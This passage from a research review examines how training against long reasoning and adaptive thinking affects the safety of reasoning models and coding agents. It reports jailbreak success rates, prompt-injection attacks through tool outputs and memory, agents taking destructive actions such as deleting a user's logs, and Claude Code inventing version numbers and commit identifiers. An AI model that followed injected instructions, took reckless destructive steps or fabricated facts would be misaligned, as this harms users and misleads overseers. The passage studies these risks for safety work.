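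Their explanation is that the reasoning itself often goes wrong. On the disguised requests, about 80% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's reasoning was unsafe, compared with 72% of its answers. Reasoning models also usually thought for longer on the prompts where they did worse than the chat models they were built from. This is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses at once has little left to reason about.

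The improvement came with a drop in QwQ-32B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 72.9% with thinking to 48.2% without it. A refusal rate also can't show whether a model has become better at spotting harm or just refuses more of everything.

Other researchers have found the same pattern by switching thinking on and off in Qwen3 models. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), thinking raised the share of 2,000 WildJailbreak requests that got harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the model with 8 billion weights, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the model with 32 billion. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) also reports that thinking makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, though inserting safety instructions into the reasoning greatly reduced the problem. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model and the 235-billion-weight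 model riskier, but made mid-sized ones safer. These studies seem to disagree about mid-sized models, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the requests and the judge as well as the model.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that thinking made all four of the Qwen3 models it tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that certain low-effort reasoning habits made this worse. These habits included justifying a first response without re-examining it and falling back on familiar options. They use few tokens, so a length penalty might encourage them even as it removes harmful overthinking.

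### Many refusals are settled before the reasoning starts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested both harmful and harmless requests, which shows whether a model is judging better or just refusing more. They used four open models with up to about 20 billion weights and sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority decision was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With thinking, three models tended to comply more and the fourth tended to refuse more. None improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

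The likely reason is that whether the models would refuse was mostly settled by the time they began reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The word the model wrote at that point barely helped predict this.

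They also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled eight answers from each cut-off point. The answers agreed with each other about as often as they would if 19 in 20 went the same way. Some of the reasoning appeared to change direction, for example from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards helping, but about 74% of these changes came when the answer was already almost fixed.

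This result is encouraging for shortening reasoning about harmful requests, because a model that recognises fraud while reading a request loses little by not writing about it. The result also makes it more plausible that an agent could recognise a deletion as dangerous without writing any reasoning, though Ri and colleagues studied chat requests, where the harm is usually visible in the prompt.

### Training on short safety reasoning

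Switching off a model's thinking leaves its weights unchanged, but training changes them and can alter how the model behaves at every thinking setting. The two can have very different effects, as they did on unanswerable questions for Zeng and colleagues' smallest model.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models to imitate safe responses to about 1,000 harmful requests, mixed with 100 harmless ones. They used four versions of the reasoning in those examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long version, with a prompt designed to prevent wavering, and GPT-4o wrote the short one. The template version went through eight categories of harm, answering yes or no to each. The last version had an empty reasoning block followed by a fixed refusal.

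Zhang and colleagues then attacked each model with 50 harmful questions, asked directly and in two disguised forms. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded, so a lower number is safer.

| Model | Before training | Long | Short | Template | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 34.7% |
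| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 26.7% |

Short and template reasoning protected the models about as well as long reasoning. The test had only 50 questions, so most of the differences among these three mean little. Training without reasoning did much worse on three models. On Qwen3-14B it gave the lowest attack rate, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

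The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary safe responses, many of which rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its disguise, such as an instruction to play a character. In a test on the smallest model, removing every other kind of flawed reasoning from the examples did not help, but also removing this hesitation cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

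The template result is encouraging for agents because it suggests that brief reasoning can work as well as long reasoning if it covers the right points. However, the training also made some models refuse more harmless requests. Qwen3-14B refused 14.7% of them after training, up from 2.7%. The experiment also trained the models by imitation, with no reward or length penalty, so nothing in the training pushed them to drop the short check once they had learned it.

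### Training with a length penalty

The two researchers who ran the spelling test measured refusals after training with a length penalty. They gave three models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, and compared versions trained with and without the penalty. For all three models, the version trained with the penalty gave terse refusals more often, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points, and gave fewer refusals with an explanation. The share of requests they helped with changed only slightly, and in different directions for different models.

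The penalty seems to have shortened the refusals without removing them. A short refusal does no harm in itself, but if an agent stops work without explaining the danger, its user is less able to avoid it.

One reward can also cover both safety and length. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) took L1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion weights, which already followed length targets, and trained them for 300 more rounds on safety prompts with random targets between 0 and 4,000 tokens. The reward combined a safety score from another model, Llama Guard 3, with L1's penalty for missing the target.

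They then tested the models on disguised harmful requests, with reasoning targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The share of safe responses was 40% at 512 tokens and rose with the length of reasoning. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits each cut the share at 512 tokens to 10%. With 8-bit weights, safety fell by only 3 to 7%, but the compressed model needed a target of 2,048 tokens to come within 1.4% of the uncompressed model's safety at 1,024.

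This is the most direct evidence here that less reasoning can make a trained model less safe, and it conflicts with the results from switching thinking off. The test's design limits this evidence. It had only 60 requests, so 40% means 24 safe responses. Only about one in eight training targets was 512 tokens or below, so the model had less practice at responding safely after little reasoning. L1 also penalises reasoning that is shorter than the target, so a model that recognised a harmful request in 50 tokens lost reward for not thinking longer, whereas an ordinary length penalty would have rewarded it for stopping.

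Balaji and colleagues also compared one trained model at several reasoning lengths, so they didn't isolate the effect of the length penalty. That would require testing a copy trained without the penalty at the same lengths. Few researchers who work on shortening reasoning look at safety. The tables of methods and test sets in Zhu and Li's 2025 survey cover dozens of methods, but only one method's entry lists a set of harmful requests.

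### Harm that a model has to work out

Thinking helps more when the harm isn't visible in any one place. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, presented each of 100 harmful requests in two ways. In one, the text given to the model contained the whole request. In the other, the text contained only fragments, none harmful enough to reveal the aim, and a neutral question prompted the model to combine them.

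Without surrounding material, the 15 tested models responded safely to every fully stated request. When the models had to piece the same requests together from fragments, the average rate of safe responses fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on how the fragments were related. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding material, the average was 95% for fully stated requests and 40% to 45% for fragmented ones.

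The models reconstructed harmless aims from similar fragments with high accuracy, so they failed mainly because they did not judge the aims they had worked out. Raising the effort level improved refusals, especially with long texts and complicated fragments, but the models still gave some unsafe responses. Their reasoning suggested that they improved partly because they recognized harmful intent better.

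These results are consistent with those of Ri and colleagues if thinking matters little for harm that a model can recognise immediately, and more for harm that it must infer. Agents often have to infer harm by combining facts that look harmless separately. For example, the request to delete a folder may have come 20 steps ago, a configuration file may show that another program uses the folder, and a log may show that the last backup failed.

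### Why refusing differs from checking

Most of the evidence for refusing a request for help with fraud is in the request itself. A model trained on many such requests can recognise a new one as it reads, and more reasoning may only give it a chance to rationalise helping.

The request "Delete old_exports to free some space" contains no such evidence. It is legitimate and the user means no harm, but carrying it out could be harmless or ruinous depending on whether a backup exists. The agent can't tell that from the prompt. It has to think to look for a backup on disk, run a command to find out, and compare the result with what the user wanted.

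More thinking makes a deletion safer only if it leads the agent to gather a missing fact or use one it already has. An agent that spends 2,000 tokens wondering whether there is a backup, without checking, still doesn't know.

Recognition can still help. Deletion commands and payments look distinctive, and a model may flag them as readily as it flags a request for help with fraud. It can simply refuse to help with fraud, but an agent that refused every deletion would be useless, so after flagging one it still needs the facts that distinguish a safe deletion from a disastrous one. Good refusal scores after training with a length penalty are therefore weak evidence that the agent will keep checking those facts. For the same reason, the results of Zhao and colleagues don't show that an agent would delete folders more safely without thinking.

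There is some evidence that agents gather and check more information when they think more. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classified agents' reasoning and actions at different effort levels. At higher effort, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from information they already had, and more on retrieving and interpreting information, verifying results and recovering from errors. Their visible actions changed a lot between no reasoning and low effort, and the pattern varied greatly between tasks.

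The agents also did more of their interpreting in visible messages and tool calls when reasoning was switched off. This resembles the disguised thinking that Gan and colleagues found in mathematics models. The study measured what the agents spent effort on, but it didn't test whether the extra verification prevented any damage.

*DeepTool* (2026) measured a model's accuracy when it had a token budget for thinking before each use of a tool. Accuracy rose with the budget and then levelled off, at larger budgets for harder tasks. A very small budget could be worse than none, because the reasoning came out shallow or cut short. If the same holds for safety checks, a length penalty that leaves an agent with a little reasoning could do more harm than one that removes it entirely.

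Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, used GPT-4.1 to label agents' work as containing too much, too little or enough reasoning. Every case labelled as too little ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. However, the label does not track the amount of thinking, so this result supports deliberation less strongly than it appears to. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens on 164 of the 165 tasks in one benchmark, and GPT-4.1 still labelled 103 of those 164 as having too little reasoning. GPT-4.1 may have been applying that label to unfinished work.

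### Agents tested with more and less thinking

Experiments that vary how much an agent thinks and then count unsafe or careless behaviour give more direct evidence. One of the most relevant, in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), found almost no effect. Agents received a report of a bug that did not exist, and the right response was to leave the code alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini left it alone 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

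The paper concludes that agents edit needlessly because nobody has told them that doing nothing is acceptable, and that thinking harder won't fix this. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The evidence that thinking has no effect is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.083 for the trend across the four effort levels is the lowest this kind of two-sided test can give with four points, even when they rise in perfect order. The data are consistent with a small benefit from thinking, but they make a large one unlikely for this model and prompt. An unnecessary edit is usually easy to reverse, so the agent had less reason to hesitate than it would before a permanent deletion.

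More thinking can make an agent less safe when the delay itself is dangerous. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models that control agents in simulated environments where events continue while the model thinks. On 36 hard tasks, raising effort above medium slowed every model's responses and worsened its overall safety score. Yet four of the models made more progress along their route per decision as effort rose, and an agent could have fewer collisions while moving and still get a worse score. This suggests that decisions could improve but still come too late. The results are a strong case for quick responses in driving or robotics, but the case is weaker for a step like deleting a folder, which will normally still be there after another 30 seconds of thought.

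*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on 285 prompts about choices with physical consequences, with four attempts at each. It measured how often models put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the consequences. More thinking made several models less likely to do this, but the trend was not consistent across models or effort levels. When the researchers inserted reasoning that gave priority to protection, the models chose protection more often. As in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the content of the reasoning affected the results in a way that its length alone could not predict.

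*Risky-Bench* (2026) tested four agents against attacks through five routes, in three settings, with thinking on and off. Thinking made every agent more vulnerable to attacks hidden in its own code, and most combinations of agent and setting more vulnerable to attacks hidden in what tools returned. For false entries in the agent's memory, the effect of thinking depended on the model, and one agent became less vulnerable in all three settings. Perhaps an agent that thinks carefully about what a tool returns also gives planted instructions more influence, but that is a guess, and it would not apply to tests without an attacker.

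Task complexity can also make an agent refuse less often. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that a Qwen3 thinking model with 235 billion parameters refused 27.2% of the time in a realistic task with tools, and 70.1% once the researchers removed the complexity of using them. The model could think in both cases, so having a reasoning block did not ensure that it considered safety. The gap also suggests that a model's refusal rate in a chat test may overstate how often it will refuse when using tools.

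*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems. The rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These figures compare models that differ in many ways, rather than effort levels, so they can't show what thinking contributed. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it trains its models with a length penalty, but if it does, the penalty did not stop destructive actions from becoming much rarer.

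The same summary reports that Mythos Preview still takes reckless shortcuts when the stakes are lower, but that Anthropic had not seen the final version repeat the severe misbehaviour of earlier ones. This pattern would be unexpected in an agent that had learned to treat every step as routine, and is what one would hope to see in an agent that spends less effort on steps where mistakes matter less. However, a developer's assessment of its own model is limited evidence, and the pattern could also arise if Anthropic had trained hardest against the worst failures.

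## Deployed agents that decide for themselves when to think

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that decide for themselves how much to think. Developers can usually choose an effort level, but within that level the model makes its own choice each time. All three companies describe that choice as depending on how complex a request is, and none mentions the consequences of a mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, performed poorly for a time in early 2026, which left an unusually detailed public record of what happens when an agent thinks too little.

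### How Anthropic describes adaptive thinking

Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* describes adaptive thinking, in which Claude evaluates on each request how complex the input is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. A simple factual question might get an immediate reply, while a tricky bug leads to long deliberation. An agent's software sends the model a new request whenever a tool returns a result, so each request is roughly one step.

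A higher effort level makes Claude more likely to think but never guarantees it. At the lowest of five levels, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, while at the highest it thinks most readily and with no limit on length. Even at the top two levels, it can skip thinking on requests that only process a tool's output. Claude usually does most of its reasoning on the first request after a user's message, and it tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

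These tendencies could lead an agent to think very little before a risky step. In the earlier example of an agent freeing disk space, the deletion comes several tool results after the user's message, perhaps late in a long conversation. Most of an agent's requests to the model are follow-ups like this. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises production data from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The agent, rather than the user, initiated 87% of calls to the model, and one user message led to 6.6 calls on average. Those figures come from another company's product, but Claude Code works in the same kind of loop.

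It often makes sense for an agent to do most of its thinking at the start, since one plan can guide several later actions, as Cheng and colleagues found. But the agent makes that plan before its tools have returned anything. If it plans to delete the largest old folder and then finds a client's contracts inside, it has to think again to realize that the plan would delete them.

Anthropic's test is whether reasoning would improve the answer. This accounts for how much reasoning lowers the chance of a mistake, but not for how much harm the mistake would do. The description of a talk on the same settings lists the trade-offs as cost, latency and quality (Anthropic, 2026), so harm would have to count as part of quality. This doesn't prove that Claude ignores stakes, because a few sentences of documentation can't fully describe a learned behaviour, and the model may well slow down before deletions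 too. Outsiders also can't tell whether a length penalty helped to teach Claude when to think.

Some of the guide's advice would be risky for an agent with dangerous tools. One suggested instruction for reducing thinking ends "When in doubt, respond directly." That may suit a customer-service bot, but an agent in doubt about a deletion should think first. Anthropic also suggests that an agent's software could encourage thinking on planning steps and discourage it on "routine confirmations". But a confirmation can be the last exchange before an agent sends a payment, and the developer has to decide which confirmations are routine without seeing the particular payment.

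Anthropic tells developers to test such instructions on a representative sample of their traffic and to compare quality on the cases that matter to them. That is good advice, but a representative sample may contain hardly any irreversible steps, so a developer worried about them would have to add some.

### Complexity at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding agents. The model adapts its thinking time to the complexity of the task. OpenAI ranked its employees' turns by how many tokens the model generated. In the bottom tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the top tenth, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing code, and iterating.

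These figures show that the model's token use varies much more between turns than its predecessor's did, as it should with adaptive thinking, but not whether the model uses fewer tokens on the turns that need less thought. OpenAI ranked turns by tokens, so the bottom tenth consists of turns where the model generated few tokens, whether the user asked a trivial question or the agent ran a short, destructive command. The token counts also combine hidden reasoning with final output, so some of the reduction may come from shorter messages.

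OpenAI's Codex product lead, Alexander Embiricos, told reporters that GPT-5-Codex has no router, or separate component that sets the amount of computation at the outset. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI upgrades Codex with a new version of GPT 5*, he said the model can adjust how long it works during the task. That could help with risky steps, since an agent may learn only halfway through a job that a folder has no backup.

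Codex has other protections against dangerous actions. By default it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without network access. It can ask for permission before potentially dangerous actions, and OpenAI trained it to run commands that verify its outputs. An agent that reliably asked before every dangerous command could think very little and still do little harm. But it would have to recognise which commands are dangerous, and the person approving them would have to know when to refuse.

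Google says in its developer guide that Gemini models by default adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the user's request. Its examples of easy tasks, for which developers could turn thinking off, include deciding whether an email asks for a meeting or only provides information. That is reasonable for a single question, but an agent clearing out an inbox would answer equally easy questions before each deletion, and a wrong answer could lead it to delete a message that somebody needed.

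### Claude Code in early 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes weeks of user complaints about its coding agent to three changes. The table also includes an earlier change, the introduction of adaptive thinking. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, dated it to 9 February on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reversed or fixed |
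|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with the model Opus 4.6 | No |
| 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug keeps deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction limits text between tool calls to 25 words | 20 April |

Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's default effort to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to freeze. In the company's internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly reduced delays on most tasks. A dialog box told users about the change, but they soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, so the company in effect decided how much their agents thought. One Hacker News commenter didn't know about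 the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

On 6 April, Cherny answered a long public complaint by pointing to adaptive thinking and the lower default effort level, and suggested that dissatisfied users raise the level. A user then sent him records of five sessions. About five hours after his first reply, Cherny reported that all five had used high effort, so the lower default could not explain the errors. The agent had invented a version number for Stripe's API, part of a commit identifier, and a list of software packages. It had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented these details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to certain turns, and said his team was investigating with the model team.

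This is the most relevant observation in the episode, because the agent apparently did not think on the steps that went wrong. It could probably have looked up the details it invented, just as it could look inside a folder before deleting it. Filling in a version number may well look simple to a model judging complexity.

But five sessions that a user chose because they had gone badly can't show how risky it is to skip thinking. Cherny did not say how many turns without reasoning were fine, and Anthropic's guide implies that such turns are common. If 25 of 40 turns had no reasoning, three fabrications would all fall on those turns 23% of the time even if thinking made no difference. The missing reasoning and the invented details may also have had the same cause, such as a confusing point in a long session.

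Cherny suggested a temporary workaround, a setting that gives the model a fixed reasoning budget instead of letting it decide how much to think on each turn. The user who had sent the sessions tried it and reported similarly poor results, including one session in which the agent kept correcting itself. Another user said the setting made a huge difference. These are two users' impressions, but the first is some evidence that skipped thinking was not the whole problem. The workaround probably no longer works, since according to the software blogger ndthuan, Anthropic rejects requests for fixed thinking budgets on its models from Claude 4.7 onwards.

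Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it took each previous step. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic began deleting this reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning. It continued working with less and less memory of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

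The bug resembled the removal test in RACE without its safeguard, since it removed reasoning whether or not later actions depended on it. An agent could have worked out early on that it must keep one folder until a backup finished, then lost that conclusion before it reached the deletion. This differs from never thinking about the folder, though the two failures might look the same in a transcript of the deletion alone.

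The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug was active when Cherny examined the five sessions, so it may have contributed to the fabrications. Anthropic's account of the episode does not include his finding about turns without reasoning. Of the three changes Anthropic blames, only the bug could explain that finding, since effort was already high and the word limit came ten days later.

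Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to be verbose, so Anthropic added an instruction to its system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After release, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested the results on a wider set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

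The drop is a little surprising because the instruction limited visible text and did not directly restrict hidden reasoning. The model may do some of its useful thinking in those visible messages, as Gan and colleagues' mathematics models did in answers that counted as direct. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, and says the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

InfoQ (2026) attributes the missed 3% drop to evaluations that were too narrow. A company that missed a drop of that size for weeks could easily miss the much smaller drop caused by losing the check in the worked example.

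Willison (2026) takes Anthropic's account to mean that the fault lay in the harness, the software around the models, and not in the models themselves. On that reading, the episode is evidence about prompts, settings and memory, and tells us little about training with length penalties. But Anthropic also makes a rare statement about training in the same account. It lists model training, prompting and changes to how the product handles thinking as ways to reduce verbosity, and says it ultimately used all of them in preparing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic has therefore trained a leading model to write less, though it may have done so with a length penalty, examples of concise answers or some other method.

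### Fewer reads before edits

The complaint that Cherny answered was based on one heavy user's logs. benvanik (2026) published the detailed figures, which cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote this document from the user's data, so its interpretations call for some caution. InfoQ attributes an analysis with the same counts to Stella Laurenzo, whom Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes as a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD.

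| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Reading a file before editing it is a check that uses a tool. If thinking less led the agent to skip this check, it lost checks on its actions as well as written reasoning. Programmers can usually undo an edit, so a bad one normally just wastes time. But an agent that stops reading files before editing them may also stop making similar checks, such as looking inside a folder before deleting it.

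The dates don't fit any single cause very well. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January, which had only two or three days of data, to 6.3 the following week, before adaptive thinking became the default. The ratio fell again, from 5.2 to 2.8, after the week in which adaptive thinking arrived. This second drop fits adaptive thinking as a cause, but it came more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The data end on 1 April, so they can't show whether the agent went back to reading more once Anthropic restored high effort.

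The user's work changed at the same time. In February the user ran one to three concurrent sessions on two parts of a project, and in early March ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the second. An agent starting on unfamiliar code will naturally read a different amount than one making repeated changes to code it already knows.

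The document's figures for thinking itself are even less certain. They are estimates based on the length of an encrypted signature attached to each block of Claude's reasoning. In 7,146 blocks with readable text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, typical thinking had fallen by 67% by late February. Cherny replied that a separate change had hidden thinking from users without reducing it, and that missing text in stored logs had probably influenced the analysis. That objection applies less to the signatures and not at all to the counts of reads and edits, which don't require access to the reasoning.

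### Records of destructive steps

The same document briefly mentions that Claude deleted the user's January logs, which contained much of the user's work. It does not describe the command or report what Claude had checked, how long it had thought, or whether a user's instruction was partly to blame. The incident is therefore nearly worthless as evidence about deliberation.

A useful record would contain the destructive command, the reasoning and tool calls that led to it, and the information the agent had at that point. It would have to go back to the start of the task, since the agent might have checked the folder ten steps before deleting it. It would also need to include similar steps that went well. Otherwise, investigators who found no written reasoning before a disastrous deletion couldn't tell whether the agent had routinely skipped it before harmless deletions too.

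Outsiders usually can't assemble all of this. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that his stored sessions contained a signature of about 600 characters where he had expected the reasoning. Anthropic holds the key to the signature and supplies only a summary of the reasoning unless a customer has an enterprise agreement. A summary might leave out a brief remark about a missing backup, or make a hurried decision look more considered than it was.

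Token counts are easier to get. The user who did the reads-and-edits analysis asked Anthropic to report how many tokens Claude spends on thinking, and its developer interface now does so with each response. Google provides a similar count for Gemini. Anyone running an agent through these interfaces can record how much it thought on the request that produced a deletion, even without reading the reasoning. A count of zero would be informative if the investigator also looked at the visible messages and earlier steps.

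Companies that run these agents at scale could learn much more from such counts than from any single incident. They could compare deletions with and without a backup, as proposed earlier, across thousands of real steps. To trace any result to a length penalty, they would still need a copy of the agent trained without one.

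## Changing how the reward prices tokens

Developers can keep a length penalty but change which attempts it applies to, how heavily it applies, and where in the text it applies. Most published designs do this to protect accuracy. In 2025, Zhu and Li sorted reinforcement learning methods for shorter reasoning into five groups, none of them defined by stakes: length penalties, variants of GRPO, awareness of difficulty, choice of thinking mode, and everything else.

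The folder deletion from the worked example is a simple test of each design. With a recorded loss of 1, making the 500-token check reduces the agent's reward by 0.032, because the length penalty is 0.05 (0.0001 per token) and the check earns back only 0.018. The published designs were tested on mathematics, logic and general questions, not on agents, so the effect each would have on the deletion is calculated from its formula.

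### Penalties that wait for accuracy

The simplest refinement is to hold the penalty back until the model is getting things right. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After Youre Right*, call theirs a lazy length penalty. They found that the length rule of Kimi k1.5, applied from the start of training, made answers collapse to very short ones and accuracy became unstable. Their version penalises an attempt only if it meets three conditions:

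- The attempt is correct.
- It is longer than the shortest correct attempt in its group by more than a tolerance, which was 200 tokens in their logic experiment.
- Accuracy on the current batch is close to the best so far, within 5 percentage points in that experiment.

An attempt that meets all three conditions gets the k1.5 length score, which falls from +0.5 for the shortest correct attempt to −0.5 for the longest. Correct attempts inside the tolerance all get +0.5. On logic puzzles, this cut the average response during training from 1,477 tokens to 889, and final accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. On three mathematics set-ups, responses during training were 11% to 33% shorter, with about the same accuracy.

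The tolerance would let an agent make a brief check, such as 150 tokens before the deletion, without penalty, so the check would be worth making even for its small effect on success. An attempt with the full 500-token check would still take the whole penalty if the other seven attempts in the group skipped the check and all eight succeeded, as under the original k1.5 rule. With the weight of 1 that Yuan and colleagues used for logic, that attempt would lose a full point. The tolerance also covers the whole response, so five brief checks in one job could together exceed it. It is measured from the shortest correct attempt, so the length allowed without penalty falls as the agent finds shorter ways to succeed.

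The accuracy condition does not prevent this. If every task in a batch were a deletion like this one, losing the check would lower accuracy from 99.8% to 98%, well within the allowed drop of 5 points.

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) rank the questions in each batch by how often the model answers them correctly, and apply a length penalty like Arora and Zanette's only to the top 20%. The rest get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. On Qwen3-8B, this method, called GRPO-λ, shortened reasoning by 47% over five benchmarks and raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 83.4%. Applying the penalty to every question for the same number of training steps shortened reasoning by 90%, but accuracy fell to 68.5%. The NeurIPS version of the paper reports reasoning 44% to 62% shorter and accuracy 0.4% to 5.9% higher.

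The failed run is some evidence against the worry about easy steps. Its accuracy on a hard competition fell from 74.1% to 32.1%, but on grade-school problems it fell only from 95.4% to 94.6%, even though the model used a tenth of the tokens. Peng and colleagues' smaller models, by contrast, had lost the most on grade-school problems, so a capable model may need very little written reasoning for easy work. These results don't show what happens when the written reasoning prompts the agent to go and look at something.

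In the deletion case, GRPO-λ applies the length penalty to the wrong jobs. A job that succeeds 98% of the time will usually rank near the top of its batch, so it gets the penalty and harder jobs don't.

Dai and colleagues also warn that overly easy training data makes reasoning length collapse quickly, and they trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly two to six times out of eight. A deletion with a 98% success rate would pass that filter about 1% of the time, so filtering would remove most of the direct pressure to shorten reasoning on jobs that consist only of the deletion. But in a longer job, the deletion may be one easy step among several difficult ones. The whole job then passes the filter, and the length penalty applies to the check before the deletion along with everything else.

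### Prices that follow difficulty

A developer can also vary the price smoothly. The Adaptive Length Penalty of Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiplies it by the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × tokens × success rate.

A small minimum penalty still discourages long responses to questions the model never solves. After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens at roughly the same accuracy. It spent 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before, so it had learned to judge difficulty better.

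The model had also learned to check less. Xiang and colleagues found that words such as "check", "verify" and "confirm" fell from 7.1 per answer to 2.4, a drop of two-thirds, while the answers as a whole shrank by half. Planning words fell by 55%. Since accuracy held up, most of the lost verification was probably redundant, but the model learned to check less on problems where a missed error loses one point.

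Under this rule, tokens spent thinking about the deletion are among the most heavily penalized. With β at 0.0001, the 500-token check incurs a penalty of 0.049, and the agent takes a net loss of 0.031 by making it. Spending 500 tokens on a logic puzzle with a 50% success rate incurs a penalty of about 0.025.

Xiang and colleagues mainly used a far lower β of 0.0000001. With the formula as printed, the penalty for the check would then be 0.00005, far less than the 0.018 the check adds to the reward. Such a small penalty probably had a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which cancels the size of the penalty whenever every attempt succeeds. Lowering β is therefore a weak safeguard unless the developer also removes the division.

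Peng and colleagues traced part of the damage from their plain length penalty to how groups set the baseline. Wrong answers carry no length penalty, so they lower the average length against which GRPO in effect compares right answers. If half the attempts in a group fail, a right answer of ordinary length looks twice as long as it should be. To correct this, they compare lengths only among right answers and then multiply the penalty by the success rate. Grade-school accuracy was 85.0%, 8.9 points higher than under the plain penalty, with 28% fewer tokens than the original model used.

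That result shows that a penalty aimed at easy problems doesn't have to make a model worse at them. But it would help little with the deletion, where nearly every attempt succeeds. The baseline was therefore hardly distorted to begin with, and the penalty stays close to full strength.

### When the attempts show which length works

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) questions the premise that harder problems need longer reasoning and easier ones less. The study sampled 64 answers to each question from Qwen3 models and compared short answers with long ones. Length made a clear difference mainly on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct answers. Length hardly mattered on easy questions, and the models failed the hardest ones at any length.

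They also found that a plain reward for short answers can end up making answers longer. When the reward penalised length in right and wrong answers alike, Qwen3-4B first wrote less, then began to write more as its wrong answers grew longer. They suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution.

Their alternative, CARE, makes no assumption about difficulty. It splits the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half and compares their accuracy:

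reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + d × tokens ÷ maximum tokens.

Here d is −1 if the shorter half did better, +1 if the longer half did better, and 0 if they tied. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.7% to 57.4%, and output length fell by 38%. The Adaptive Length Penalty reached 54.9% with slightly more tokens.

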